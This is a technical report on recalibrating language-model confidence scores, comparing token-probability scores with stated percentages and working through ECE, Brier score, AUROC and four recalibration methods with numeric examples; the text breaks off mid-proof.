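# Recalibrating language-model confidence: token probabilities versus stated numbers

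## The two kinds of confidence score and how calibration is measured

A language model's confidence is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely something is, usually that an answer the model has just given is correct. Confidence is calibrated if it matches observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Raw confidence is often poorly calibrated. Recalibration corrects it after training, using a small function fitted to past cases with known outcomes.

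A language model's answer can have two kinds of confidence score. A program computes a token score from the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens (words, pieces of words or symbols) in its answer. A stated confidence, called verbalized confidence in the research literature, is a probability that the model writes out as text, such as "85%". Some model services return only text, so their users can use only the stated confidence.

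Pretraining on large amounts of text produces a base model, which predicts the next token. Instruction tuning then trains the base model to follow requests. In this report, the term includes training on human preferences unless a study separates the two.

### From logits to a token score

At each step of generation the model computes one unnormalised number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that sum to 1:

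$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the only candidates are the option letters A, B, C and D, with logits 4, 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4, 2.7 and 1, so A gets a probability of 0.83. With two candidates, the formula depends only on the difference between their logits, which equals the log-odds of the first candidate, $\log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is its probability. Writers on calibration often call the log-odds a logit too. Any probability has log-odds, including one that the model wrote as text.

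The simplest token score is the probability a model gives to its chosen letter on a multiple-choice question. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, stressed that the model must see the lettered options before it chooses. Otherwise the probability of a single answer is split between wordings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Even with lettered options, the model gives some probability to spaces, punctuation and the openings of sentences. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) therefore distinguishes the raw probability of the letter from its share of the total probability on valid letters. If A has 0.60 and all four letters together have 0.80, the raw score is 0.60 and the normalised score is 0.75. The paper takes both scores from the first generated token, which is the wrong token to use if the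 model reasons at length before it answers.

An answer of several tokens has a probability equal to the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the text before it. Products shrink with length, so the usual remedy is to take the $T$-th root for an answer of $T$ tokens, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, set out:

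$$s(y) = \left( \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right)^{1/T}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer the model has already produced. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a product of 0.36 and a length-normalised likelihood of 0.71. Neither figure is the probability that the answer is true. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) points out that token probabilities express uncertainty over how to word a claim, so when a true claim has many good paraphrases, each one can have a low probability.

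A token-probability score also depends on the prompt that precedes the answer, so it means little unless that prompt is known. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five open instruction-tuned models on four question-answering datasets and computed the length-normalised likelihood of the same answers after different prompts. The mean score was 0.149 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had produced it.

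One way to avoid the wording problem is to ask the model whether its own answer is true. Kadavath and colleagues showed a model a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False, and used the probability of the "True" option as a score they called P(True). P(True) is still a token probability, but it is the probability of a verdict, so it isn't split among the many ways to phrase the answer. In their 2022 models, P(True) was poorly calibrated and tended to sit near 50% when the prompt had no worked examples. Adding examples improved its calibration.

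### A stated confidence is also generated text

Getting a stated confidence takes only a prompt. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) uses a one-stage form that begins "Provide your best guess and the probability that it is correct", and a two-stage form that collects the answer first and asks for its probability in a second turn. Later studies vary the scale and the order. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) treats a response as a reasoning trace, then an answer, then a confidence, so the number is conditional on everything the model has already written. When responses contained no usable number, Kim and Kang dropped those rows, whereas Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, counted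 them as wrong answers given with full confidence.

The model generates a stated confidence such as "95" like any other text, so the digits have token probabilities too. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies the softmax to only the logits of the tokens 0 to 100, which gives the model's full distribution over the percentages it might have stated. Where the tokenizer splits 95 into 9 and 5, *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) takes an expected value over the possible digits at each position. If the model would write 95 with probability 0.7 and 85 with probability 0.3, the expected value is 92. The 0.7 is the probability that the model writes "95", not its confidence in the answer. A user who receives only text sees a single draw from this distribution.

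The stated number is usually high. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from three open models, and fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) tested five small models, with at most 7 billion parameters, and found that 13,121 of 15,000 responses on a 0-to-100 scale stated 90 or more. The study also offered the models a bet that gave one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and nothing for a pass. Answering has an expected gain of $p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2$, which is positive for any $p$ above two thirds, so a model that put its chances at 90% would never pass. The models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had stated 90 or more. This makes it hard to read the stated number as a report of one fixed inner quantity,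 although it may still carry information that a recalibrator can use.

### What the number is about

A probability must be checked against a label that records the same event. For question answering, Kim and Kang require the token score, the stated confidence and the correctness label to refer to the same answer to the same question. The label also depends on the grading method. Across 15 of their 20 combinations of model and dataset, switching from a lenient string comparison to exact match lowered mean accuracy from 0.493 to 0.387, although the answers were unchanged.

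Small changes to the question about confidence change which event the probability refers to. Kadavath and colleagues distinguished P(True), the probability that a particular answer is correct, from P(IK), the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it proposes an answer. If 20 of 30 sampled answers to a question are right, the target for P(IK) is 0.67, while each answer has its own P(True) label, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

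With agents, which are models that take actions through software, the events move further apart. Take an agent with the job of freeing disk space. It reports that a certain folder holds only temporary files, deletes the folder, and frees the space. Unknown to it, the folder held the only copy of a customer's records. Three labels describe this one episode:

- **Correctness:** the claim about the folder was false, so the label is 0.
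- **Task success:** the disk has the space the user asked for, so the label is 1.
- **Harm:** the deletion destroyed something of value, so the label is 1.

None of these probabilities can be calculated from another. The probability of harm is not 1 minus the probability of success, because a task can succeed and still cause harm, or fail without causing any. Success and harm also need their own grading rules, which specify what counts, who decides, and how long after the action to check. The probability of the tokens in a delete command is the chance that the model issues that command, and any relation to the chance of harm is coincidental. To get a token score for harm, one has to ask the model whether the action would cause harm and read the probability of "yes", as P(True) does for correctness.

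### Calibration, discrimination and three metrics

Let $p_i$ be the confidence in case $i$ and $y_i$ its label, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, for $N$ cases. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, gave the definition of perfect calibration that most later work adopts. In the notation used here it is:

$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid P = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1]$$

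Discrimination is a separate property: how well the score ranks the cases where the event happens above the cases where it does not.

A finite sample rarely has enough cases at each exact value of $p$ to check the definition directly, so the expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the cases into $M$ bins of similar confidence. In each bin $B_m$ it compares the mean confidence $\bar p_m$ with the observed frequency $\bar y_m$, and it averages the gaps, weighted by the size of the bin:

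$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \, \left| \bar y_m - \bar p_m \right|$$

The expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how cases are divided into bins. Guo and colleagues used bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues used bins with equal numbers of cases. Ghosh and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.050 for one of their scores with 15 bins and 0.034 for the same score with 10.

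The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

If the true probability of an event is $\pi$ and the forecast is $p$, the expected Brier score is $\pi(1-p)^2 + (1-\pi)p^2$, which rearranges to $(p-\pi)^2 + \pi(1-\pi)$. The first term vanishes only at $p = \pi$, so an honest forecast is the best one. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Over a whole dataset the Brier score splits into three parts, under a decomposition from weather forecasting that Ghosh and colleagues applied to language models:

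$$\mathrm{BS} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is the weighted mean of $(\bar p_m - \bar y_m)^2$, the squared counterpart of ECE. Resolution is the weighted mean of $(\bar y_m - \bar y)^2$, where $\bar y$ is the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. It is larger when the frequency of the event varies more between bins. Uncertainty is $\bar y(1-\bar y)$, which the forecasts do not affect. The equation is exact when all the scores within each bin are equal.

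AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. Draw one case where the event happened, with confidence $P^+$, and one where it did not, with confidence $P^-$. Then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(P^+ > P^-) + \tfrac{1}{2} \Pr(P^+ = P^-)$$

A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random ranking scores 0.5. Ties count as half, which matters for stated confidences because they cluster at 90 and 95.

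### A constant score can have perfect calibration

Suppose a model answers ten questions, gets seven right, and gives every answer a confidence of 0.7. All ten answers fall in one bin, where the mean confidence and the accuracy are both 0.7, so the ECE is zero. But all $7 \times 3 = 21$ pairs of a right and a wrong answer are ties, so the AUROC is 0.5 and nobody could use the confidence score to decide which answers to check.

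| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 on every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 on every answer | 0.25 | 0.2725 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 on the right answers, 0.4 on the wrong ones | 0.40 | 0.16 | 1.0 |

The third score has the worst ECE of the three but is the most valuable, since it separates right answers from wrong ones without a mistake. The Brier score reflects this separation, while ECE does not. For a constant confidence $q$ at accuracy $a$, *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) gives the Brier score as $q^2 + a(1-2q)$, which reproduces the first two rows. Both metrics can be misleading when events are rare. If 2% of an agent's actions cause harm, a constant estimate of 0.02 has zero ECE and a Brier score of only 0.0196, but it flags none of the harmful actions.

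Stated confidence came close to the constant score in a study by Ghosh and colleagues, which compared it with the agreement among ten sampled answers on 842 questions. The models got 28% of the questions right. Stated confidence had the better ECE (0.033 against 0.068, with ten bins), so anyone comparing ECE alone would have chosen it. But it stayed near the base rate and was less informative, with half the resolution of agreement (0.032 against 0.064) and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147).

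### Recalibrators and calibration sets

A recalibrator is a function, fitted after training, that maps a raw score to a corrected probability without changing the model. The usual choices are temperature scaling, Platt scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning. In the table above, a recalibrator could move the constant 0.95 to 0.70 and bring its ECE to zero, but no function of a constant can separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Mapping 0.6 to 1 and 0.4 to 0 would correct the third score.

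The calibration set is the set of labelled cases used to fit the recalibrator. It has to be separate from the test cases, or the reported error will make the method look better than it is. Ghosh and colleagues divided each block of 500 questions into 300 for training, 100 for calibration and 100 for testing. Tian and colleagues split their data into five parts, fitted a temperature on one and measured the error on the other four, then repeated this for each part. Guo and colleagues state the assumption behind all such splits, that the calibration and test cases come from the same distribution.

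## How the four methods correct a score

An agent finishes 100 tasks and, after each one, states the probability that it succeeded. It states 0.80 on 30 tasks, 0.90 on 50 and 0.95 on 20. A grader then finds 18, 25 and 14 successes in the three groups, so the observed frequencies are 0.60, 0.50 and 0.70. With one bin per stated value, the raw ECE is

$$0.3 \times 0.20 + 0.5 \times 0.40 + 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.31$$

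The agent's mean confidence is 0.88, but it succeeded on 57% of the tasks. The four usual recalibrators each give a different correction when fitted to this record.

### Histogram binning

Histogram binning replaces a score with the frequency of the event among past cases that had similar scores. The user fixes the edges of $M$ bins, sorts the calibration cases into them, and stores one number per bin:

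$$\theta_m = \frac{1}{|B_m|} \sum_{i \in B_m} y_i$$

A new case gets the $\theta_m$ of the bin its score falls in. The method takes one number as input and fits $M$ parameters. As Guo and colleagues point out, the bin's frequency also minimises the squared error within the bin.

The method comes from Zadrozny and Elkan's 2001 paper, *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers*. They wanted to decide which people a charity should write to. A letter cost $0.68, so it was worth sending only if the probability of a donation was above 0.68 divided by the expected gift in dollars. The threshold is 0.068 for a person likely to give $10 and 0.034 for one likely to give $20, so a ranking of donors isn't enough to decide who gets a letter. Zadrozny and Elkan sorted their training cases by score and divided them into ten bins of equal size. They used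 few bins so that each would have enough cases for a stable average, and accepted that the method could then give only ten different probabilities.

For the 100 tasks, using one bin per stated value gives corrected probabilities of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.70. A task with a stated 0.90 now gets a lower probability than one with a stated 0.80. This reversal may well be noise, because the two frequencies differ by 0.10 and the standard error of that difference is about 0.11.

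### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression rules out such reversals. It looks for the non-decreasing function $f$ that minimises the squared error on the calibration set:

$$\min_f \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( f(s_i) - y_i \right)^2 \quad \text{subject to } f(s) \le f(s') \text{ whenever } s \le s'$$

Here $s_i$ is the raw score of case $i$, again a single number. Fawcett and Niculescu-Mizil (2007) credit a 2002 paper by Zadrozny and Elkan with bringing the technique to classifier scores. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which dates from the 1950s, finds the solution exactly:

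1. Sort the cases by score. Put all cases with the same score in one block and give the block its observed frequency.
2. Go through the blocks from left to right. If a block has a higher frequency than its right-hand neighbour, merge the two and recompute the frequency from their combined cases.
3. After a merge, step back and compare the new block with the one on its left, because the merge may have created a new violation.
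4. Stop when no block has a higher frequency than the next.

The rule about equal scores in step 1 matters a lot for stated confidence because most cases share a few values. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (Khan and Misri, 2026) includes a short implementation that follows this rule.

In the example, 0.60 is followed by 0.50, so the algorithm merges the first two blocks into one with a value of $43/80 = 0.5375$. The next block has 0.70, which is higher, so the algorithm stops. Stated confidences of 0.80 and 0.90 both become 0.5375, and a stated 0.95 becomes 0.70.

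The number of fitted parameters depends on the data, which determine how many blocks remain, here two. Guo and colleagues call isotonic regression a strict generalisation of histogram binning because it chooses the bin edges and bin values together. That is a little too strong, since the order constraint excludes some binned maps, including the one in this example with values 0.60, 0.50 and 0.70.

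Brümmer (2013) showed in *The PAV algorithm optimizes binary proper scoring rules* that the same solution is optimal for every regular proper scoring rule on two outcomes. Using log loss instead of squared error would therefore give the same steps.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

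A $T$ above 1 flattens the distribution and a $T$ below 1 sharpens it. Neither changes the order of the options, so the model's chosen answer stays the same. $T$ is the only fitted parameter, and it is usually chosen to minimize the negative log-likelihood (also called log loss or cross-entropy), which is the sum of $-\log q$ for the outcomes that occurred. The fitted $T$ is separate from the sampling temperature, which a user sets when generating text and which affects the tokens the model produces. Recalibration adjusts the score afterwards.

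Guo and colleagues introduced temperature scaling for neural networks in 2017 and knew of no earlier use in calibration. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) trace it to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used the inverse temperature $\beta = 1/T$ to test whether forecasts of a yes-or-no event were calibrated. A $\beta$ of 1 meant that they were, and a $\beta$ between 0 and 1 meant, in Cox's words, that the "probabilities vary too much", as they usually do when a model is overconfident.

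Unlike the other three methods, temperature scaling takes a whole vector of logits, so two answers with the same top probability can get different corrections. With $T = 2$, an answer with probability 0.80 is corrected to 0.67 if its only rival has 0.20, but to 0.50 if it has four rivals with 0.05 each. Temperature scaling can therefore reorder answers to different questions, although it never reorders the options within one question. For example, an answer with 0.75 and a single rival is corrected to 0.63, which ranks it above the 0.80 answer with four rivals.

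Temperature scaling can change a model's confidence scores substantially. Khan and Misri applied it to Laya, a small open model that returns a probability for each option in a list. On questions with twelve options, Laya's median confidence was 0.999 before scaling. Afterward, the middle 80% of its confidence scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.93.

#### How a stated number enters the formula

The logits themselves are not necessary. Mattei and Loureiro show that the logarithms of the probabilities $\pi_k$ do just as well:

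$$\mathrm{softmax}(\beta z)_k = \mathrm{softmax}(\beta \log \pi)_k = \frac{\pi_k^{\beta}}{\sum_{j} \pi_j^{\beta}}$$

The log-probabilities of the options differ from their logits by the same constant, and the softmax cancels any constant that all the options share. A user with only the probabilities can therefore apply the temperature $T$ by raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

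A stated probability $p$ for a yes-or-no event is a distribution over two outcomes, $p$ and $1-p$. Putting both into the power form gives

$$q = \frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}} = \sigma\!\left( \frac{1}{T} \log \frac{p}{1-p} \right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

This correction divides the log-odds of the stated number by $T$ and converts the result back into a probability. Tian and colleagues wrote their correction of stated confidence in the power form, $\tilde p_i \propto p_i^{\beta}$, and fitted $\beta$ by negative log-likelihood. The proportionality sign means that the powers must be divided by their sum. Without that step, raising 0.90 to the power 0.136 gives 0.986, which makes an overconfident score more overconfident.

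For the 100 tasks, let $x_i$ be the log-odds of the stated number: 1.386 for 0.80, 2.197 for 0.90 and 2.944 for 0.95. The loss has its minimum where its derivative is zero, which means

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i \left( y_i - q_i \right) = 0$$

The solution is $\beta = 0.136$, or $T = 7.34$, and the corrected values are 0.547, 0.574 and 0.599. A temperature this large pushes every score close to one half. No temperature can move a score across one half, as the next section proves.

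Finding $T$ is easy in most cases. Mattei and Loureiro prove that the loss is convex in $\beta$, with a unique minimum if the calibration set contains at least one misclassification. For a stated number, a misclassification is a failure with a score above 0.5 or a success with a score below 0.5. If there are no misclassifications, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero. If all 100 tasks had succeeded, the fitted map would have changed every stated 0.80 to 1. Mattei and Loureiro mention two remedies. One is to forbid any $T$ below 1, so that the corrected score is never more confident than the original, and the other is to smooth the labels slightly.

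### Platt scaling

Platt scaling fits a logistic regression with one input, the raw score:

$$q = \sigma(a x + b)$$

Platt scaling has two parameters, a slope $a$ and an intercept $b$. Platt (1999) designed it for support vector machines, classifiers that output any real number rather than a probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that, for two classes, temperature scaling is the special case with $b = 0$ and $a = 1/T$. The intercept adds the same amount to every log-odds, so it can correct a model whose probabilities are consistently too high.

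The loss is again negative log-likelihood, but Platt replaced the labels 1 and 0 with slightly softer targets. With $N_+$ positive and $N_-$ negative cases, they are

$$t_+ = \frac{N_+ + 1}{N_+ + 2}, \qquad t_- = \frac{1}{N_- + 2}$$

*Probability Calibration Trees* explains these values as the result of applying Bayes' rule with a uniform prior over the labels. With 57 successes and 43 failures, the values are 0.983 for a success and 0.022 for a failure. Many later implementations use the plain labels, 1 and 0. On the 100 tasks, plain labels give a slope of $a = 0.165$ and $b = -0.065$, and the corrected values are 0.541, 0.574 and 0.604. The softened targets lower the slope only to 0.159.

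Softening the labels matters more when a small calibration set separates perfectly, meaning that every success scores above every failure. With plain labels, there is then no finite best slope. Khan and Misri found a milder version of this problem in one group of questions, where the data were nearly separable. A standard fitting routine produced slopes as large as 79,820, and the average calibration error on held-out cases was 0.139. Limiting the size of each fitting step reduced that error to 0.078.

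Lin, Lin and Weng, in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, proved that Platt's fitting problem is convex, and strictly convex unless all the scores are equal. If a model states 0.95 every time, many pairs of $a$ and $b$ fit equally well, but they all give the same corrected probability. They also found a bug in Platt's published pseudocode, which computed the loss with a leftover target value instead of each case's own. On one of their two datasets, the old code averaged 589 overflow errors per fit and their replacement had none, which is a good reason to use a maintained library.

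Platt scaling can take a stated confidence as either the raw probability $p$ or its log-odds. With log-odds, $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ return the original probability, so the method can leave an already calibrated score unchanged. No choice of $a$ and $b$ does this with raw $p$. Khan and Misri use the log-odds.

### The four corrections side by side

The table below gives the fitted results for the 100 tasks. ECE uses one bin for each distinct corrected value.

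| Method | Fitted parameters | 0.80 becomes | 0.90 becomes | 0.95 becomes | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.800 | 0.900 | 0.950 | 0.31 | 0.344 |
| Histogram binning | 3 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.239 |
| Isotonic regression | 2 blocks | 0.538 | 0.538 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.241 |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 0.547 | 0.574 | 0.599 | 0.073 | 0.245 |
| Platt scaling | 2 | 0.541 | 0.574 | 0.604 | 0.074 | 0.245 |

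The two ECEs of zero are guaranteed, because both methods copy the observed frequencies of the same tasks they are tested on. Khan and Misri measured how much the ECE rises on new cases. When isotonic regression and histogram binning were fitted and tested on the same data, both had an average ECE of 0.000 over the study's groups of questions. When each case was corrected by a map fitted on other cases, the average was 0.108 for isotonic regression and 0.059 for histogram binning. The ECE of temperature scaling hardly changed (0.074 and 0.073).

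Most of the improvement in the Brier score comes from lowering the average confidence. Assigning 0.57 to every task would give a Brier score of 0.245, about the same as temperature or Platt scaling. The stated numbers in this example carry very little information about which tasks succeeded, so the two smooth methods map them all to nearly the same value.

The ECE column also depends on how the scores are binned. With ten bins of equal width, all three temperature-scaled values fall between 0.5 and 0.6, and the ECE drops from 0.073 to 0.001. Platt scaling's 0.604 falls in the next bin, and its ECE is 0.038. The two maps never differ by more than 0.006, so temperature scaling's apparent advantage comes only from where the bin edge lies.

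The methods also differ in how they handle scores that did not appear during calibration. Suppose the agent states a confidence of 0.85 for the first time. Temperature scaling corrects it to 0.559 and Platt scaling to 0.555, since both are smooth curves. Khan and Misri's isotonic code uses the block that ends at the next higher calibration score, which gives 0.538. Histogram binning can correct it only if the user chose bins that cover 0.85.

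Much of temperature scaling's reputation comes from the original experiments by Guo and colleagues. On a 110-layer network that sorted images into 100 classes, it cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, against 2.7% for histogram binning and 5.0% for isotonic regression. But temperature scaling used all 100 logits, whereas the other two methods treated each class as a separate yes-or-no problem and then recombined the results. On the only two-class dataset, film reviews labelled positive or negative, isotonic regression had the lowest error of the three (1.65%, against 1.84% for temperature scaling and 1.93% for histogram binning). A single stated confidence is much closer to the two-class case, so the image results are weak grounds for preferring temperature scaling for stated confidences. The section on text-only APIs covers how many labels each method needs.

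### Applying softmax to a probability

Most code for temperature scaling expects logits. If a program passes it stated probabilities instead, the code applies a softmax to numbers that are already a distribution. Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, call this re-softmaxing. A stated 0.90 with 0.10 for the alternative becomes

$$\frac{e^{0.9}}{e^{0.9} + e^{0.1}} = 0.69$$

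before any temperature has had an effect. For $K$ options, they prove that every output $q_i$ of the repeated softmax obeys

$$\frac{1}{K-1+e} \;\le\; q_i \;\le\; \frac{e}{K-1+e}$$

Every probability lies between 0 and 1, so its exponential lies between 1 and $e$. The output for an option is largest when that option has probability 1 and the rest have 0, which gives the upper bound. It is smallest when another option has probability 1, which gives the lower bound. A probability of 1 becomes 0.73 with 2 options, 0.35 with 6, and 0.044 with 60.

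A fitted temperature can undo much of this flattening. Dividing the probabilities by a small $\tau$ before the softmax spreads them out again, so the fitted $\tau$ comes out lower than it should be. It then reflects both the model's miscalibration and the compensation for the extra softmax, so a value below 1 no longer means that the model was underconfident.

For a single stated number, the faulty procedure computes $\sigma((2p-1)/\tau)$. This is Platt scaling on the raw probability, with the slope fixed at $2/\tau$ and the intercept at $-1/\tau$. On the 100 tasks, the fitted $\tau$ is 2.71, while the correct temperature is 7.34. The faulty procedure still gives corrected values of 0.555, 0.573 and 0.582, close to those of the correct procedure, so the mistake can be hard to notice from the output alone.

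Wang, Szarvas and colleagues correct this by taking logarithms first, $z_i = \log p_i + c$, and then applying temperature scaling. They call the $z_i$ approximate logits because a softmax discards the constant $c$, which cannot be recovered. Mattei and Loureiro prove an identity which implies that the constant has no effect on temperature scaling, and Wang, Szarvas and colleagues got identical results when they tested different constants. Tian and colleagues had used the equivalent power form a year earlier, so their temperature-scaled figures do not contain the error.

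#### Results on Claude and Mixtral

Wang, Szarvas and colleagues tested three older models from 2023 and early 2024: Claude 2, Claude 3 Sonnet and Mixtral 8×7B. They asked each model for a full probability distribution over the labels in three classification tasks, which used film reviews from IMDB (2 labels), short texts expressing an emotion (6 labels) and requests to a voice assistant from Amazon's Massive dataset (60 labels). With the logarithm included and the models sampled at temperature zero, temperature scaling lowered ECE in all nine combinations of model and task. ECE fell most for Mixtral on the emotion task, from 16.9% to 4.9%.

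The table also includes the faulty procedure for comparison. "Log" means temperature scaling on the logarithms, and "twice" means a second softmax on the stated probabilities. Both use the same test cases.

| Task and model | ECE, log | ECE, twice | Log loss, log | Log loss, twice | Temperature, log | Temperature, twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, Claude 2 | 3.1% | 1.6% | 0.244 | 0.224 | 1.12 | 0.30 |
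| IMDB, Claude 3 | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.184 | 0.175 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| IMDB, Mixtral | 1.8% | 2.4% | 0.276 | 0.213 | 1.39 | 0.31 |
| Emotion, Claude 2 | 3.2% | 3.4% | 1.450 | 1.330 | 1.26 | 0.29 |
| Emotion, Claude 3 | 4.1% | 4.8% | 2.240 | 1.319 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| Emotion, Mixtral | 5.0% | 8.8% | 1.980 | 1.354 | 1.75 | 0.37 |
| Massive, Claude 2 | 7.1% | 5.0% | 2.285 | 1.539 | 1.53 | 0.17 |
| Massive, Claude 3 | 7.3% | 2.2% | 1.830 | 1.185 | 1.60 | 0.16 |
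| Massive, Mixtral | 10.0% | 6.5% | 2.460 | 1.738 | 1.65 | 0.17 |

The faulty procedure had the lower ECE in five rows and the higher in four, and its average was slightly lower, 3.9% against 4.7%. Wang, Szarvas and colleagues argue that it is still not a correct calibration procedure, because it first flattens the distribution and then needs an artificially small temperature to sharpen it again. The temperatures support this. On IMDB, Claude 2 was overconfident (temperature 1.12) and Claude 3 underconfident (0.64), but this difference doesn't show in the last column, where every value is far below 1.

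Their reply does not account for the log loss, though, which was lower under the faulty procedure in all nine rows. Log loss is a proper scoring rule and these are held-out cases, so a user who only wanted good probabilities would have done better with the faulty procedure. A probable reason is the treatment of stated zeros. The second softmax caps confidence, at 0.96 with two labels and a $\tau$ of 0.31, whereas the logarithmic version has no cap. Wang, Szarvas and colleagues add $10^{-9}$ to each probability before taking the logarithm, so if Mixtral gives a film review's true label a probability of exactly zero, the log loss for that review is still about 15 after temperature scaling. A few such cases can dominate the average. If this explanation is right, it would be better to keep the logarithm and handle the zeros less drastically.

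### Stated values of exactly 0 or 1

A stated 1.00 has infinite log-odds, so temperature scaling and Platt scaling need a limit on how extreme an input can be. Histogram binning and isotonic regression don't use logarithms, so they can take 0 and 1 as they are.

The limit can determine the fit. Suppose the agent in the example also states 1.00 on ten further tasks, of which six succeed. If the program replaces 1.00 with 0.995, the fitted temperature is 8.7 and a stated 0.90 becomes 0.563. If it adds $10^{-9}$ to the zero instead, the ten new tasks get log-odds of 20.7, almost ten times those of a stated 0.90. These ten tasks out of 110 then raise the temperature to 31.5, which moves the corrected scores for all the others close to one half, and a stated 0.90 becomes 0.517.

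Khan and Misri saw the same dependence in real data. The probabilities in their logs were rounded to four decimals, and 99% of the twelve-option questions had at least one option at exactly zero. The fitted temperature was 4.20 with a floor of $10^{-9}$, 2.84 with $10^{-6}$ and 2.25 with half the rounding step. The average calibration error stayed between 0.076 and 0.077, so the correction was sound. However, the temperature had little meaning without the floor used to fit it.

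Half the rounding step is a sensible default limit for stated confidence too. When a model states whole percentages, 99.6% and 100% both appear as 100%, so a stated 100% supports a score of at most about 0.995. The limit is part of the recalibrator, whatever its value, so the program must apply the same one to new cases.

Asking for more decimals reduces the pile-up at round values but can change some scores sharply. Wang, Szarvas and colleagues found that without further instruction the models mostly used the eleven values 0.0, 0.1, ..., 1.0. They then asked Claude 3 for two decimals on the IMDB reviews. ECE after temperature scaling rose from 1.0% to 1.8%, while the largest gap in any single bin fell from 52.5 to 10.2 percentage points. Over 95% of the probabilities changed by less than 0.2, but in two reviews that they print, the probability of a positive label fell from 0.9 to 0.15 when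 only the number of requested decimals changed. A recalibrator fitted on answers to one prompt may therefore be wrong for another, even if the prompts differ only in formatting.

### Distributions that do not sum to 1, and replies without a number

When a model states a probability for every option, the numbers may not sum to 1. Claude 2 and Claude 3 gave distributions that did in over 95% of cases on the IMDB and emotion tasks. Mixtral's distributions summed to 1 in 75% and 74% of cases on those two tasks, and in 58% on the 60-label task. The power form corrects this without an extra step because it divides by the sum. If a model states 0.90 for success and 0.20 for failure, then at $T = 1$ the corrected pair is 0.82 and 0.18.

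A program should still record the original sum. A total of 1.02 probably comes from rounding, but a total of 0.6 may mean that the parser missed an option, and rescaling would hide the error. If there is only one stated number, $p$, the sum can't reveal an error because the program computes the other probability as $1-p$.

Some replies contain no usable number. Wang, Szarvas and colleagues found that this happened mainly because a model refused to assign a sentiment or emotion to a text, or added words that broke the parser. They reran the prompt, either unchanged or slightly reworded, until further attempts brought no improvement, then left out the remaining cases. This excluded few replies, leaving 2,932 usable ones from Mixtral and 2,973 from Claude 3 on the 60-label test set.

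Leaving out cases without a stated number is harmless in a benchmark if they are few, but an agent in use has already acted, or is about to, and someone still needs a probability. Nikas, Subramani and Mueller counted a missing number as full confidence, which penalises the model for the omission but gives little indication of how often such actions succeed. A simple alternative with histogram binning is to give missing numbers their own bin and use its observed success rate. If the agent leaves out the number on 20 calibration tasks and succeeds on 8 of them, the estimate for the next such task is 0.40. If the program will ask again after a failed parse, it has to do so on the calibration set as well, or the recalibrator will be fitted to one kind of reply and applied to another.

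## What can be proved about correcting either score

A recalibrator uses only the score, not the question, the answer or the action, so simple algebra can prove limits on what it can achieve. The proofs below apply to both token scores and stated confidences, except where a score is a full list of option probabilities.

### A strictly increasing map keeps the ranking

Suppose a system accepts an answer when its score $s$ is at least some threshold $t$, and sends the rest to a person. Its coverage is the share of answers it accepts, and its error is the share of those that are wrong. Now replace every score with $g(s)$, where $g$ is strictly increasing. Then

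$$g(s) \ge g(t) \iff s \ge t$$

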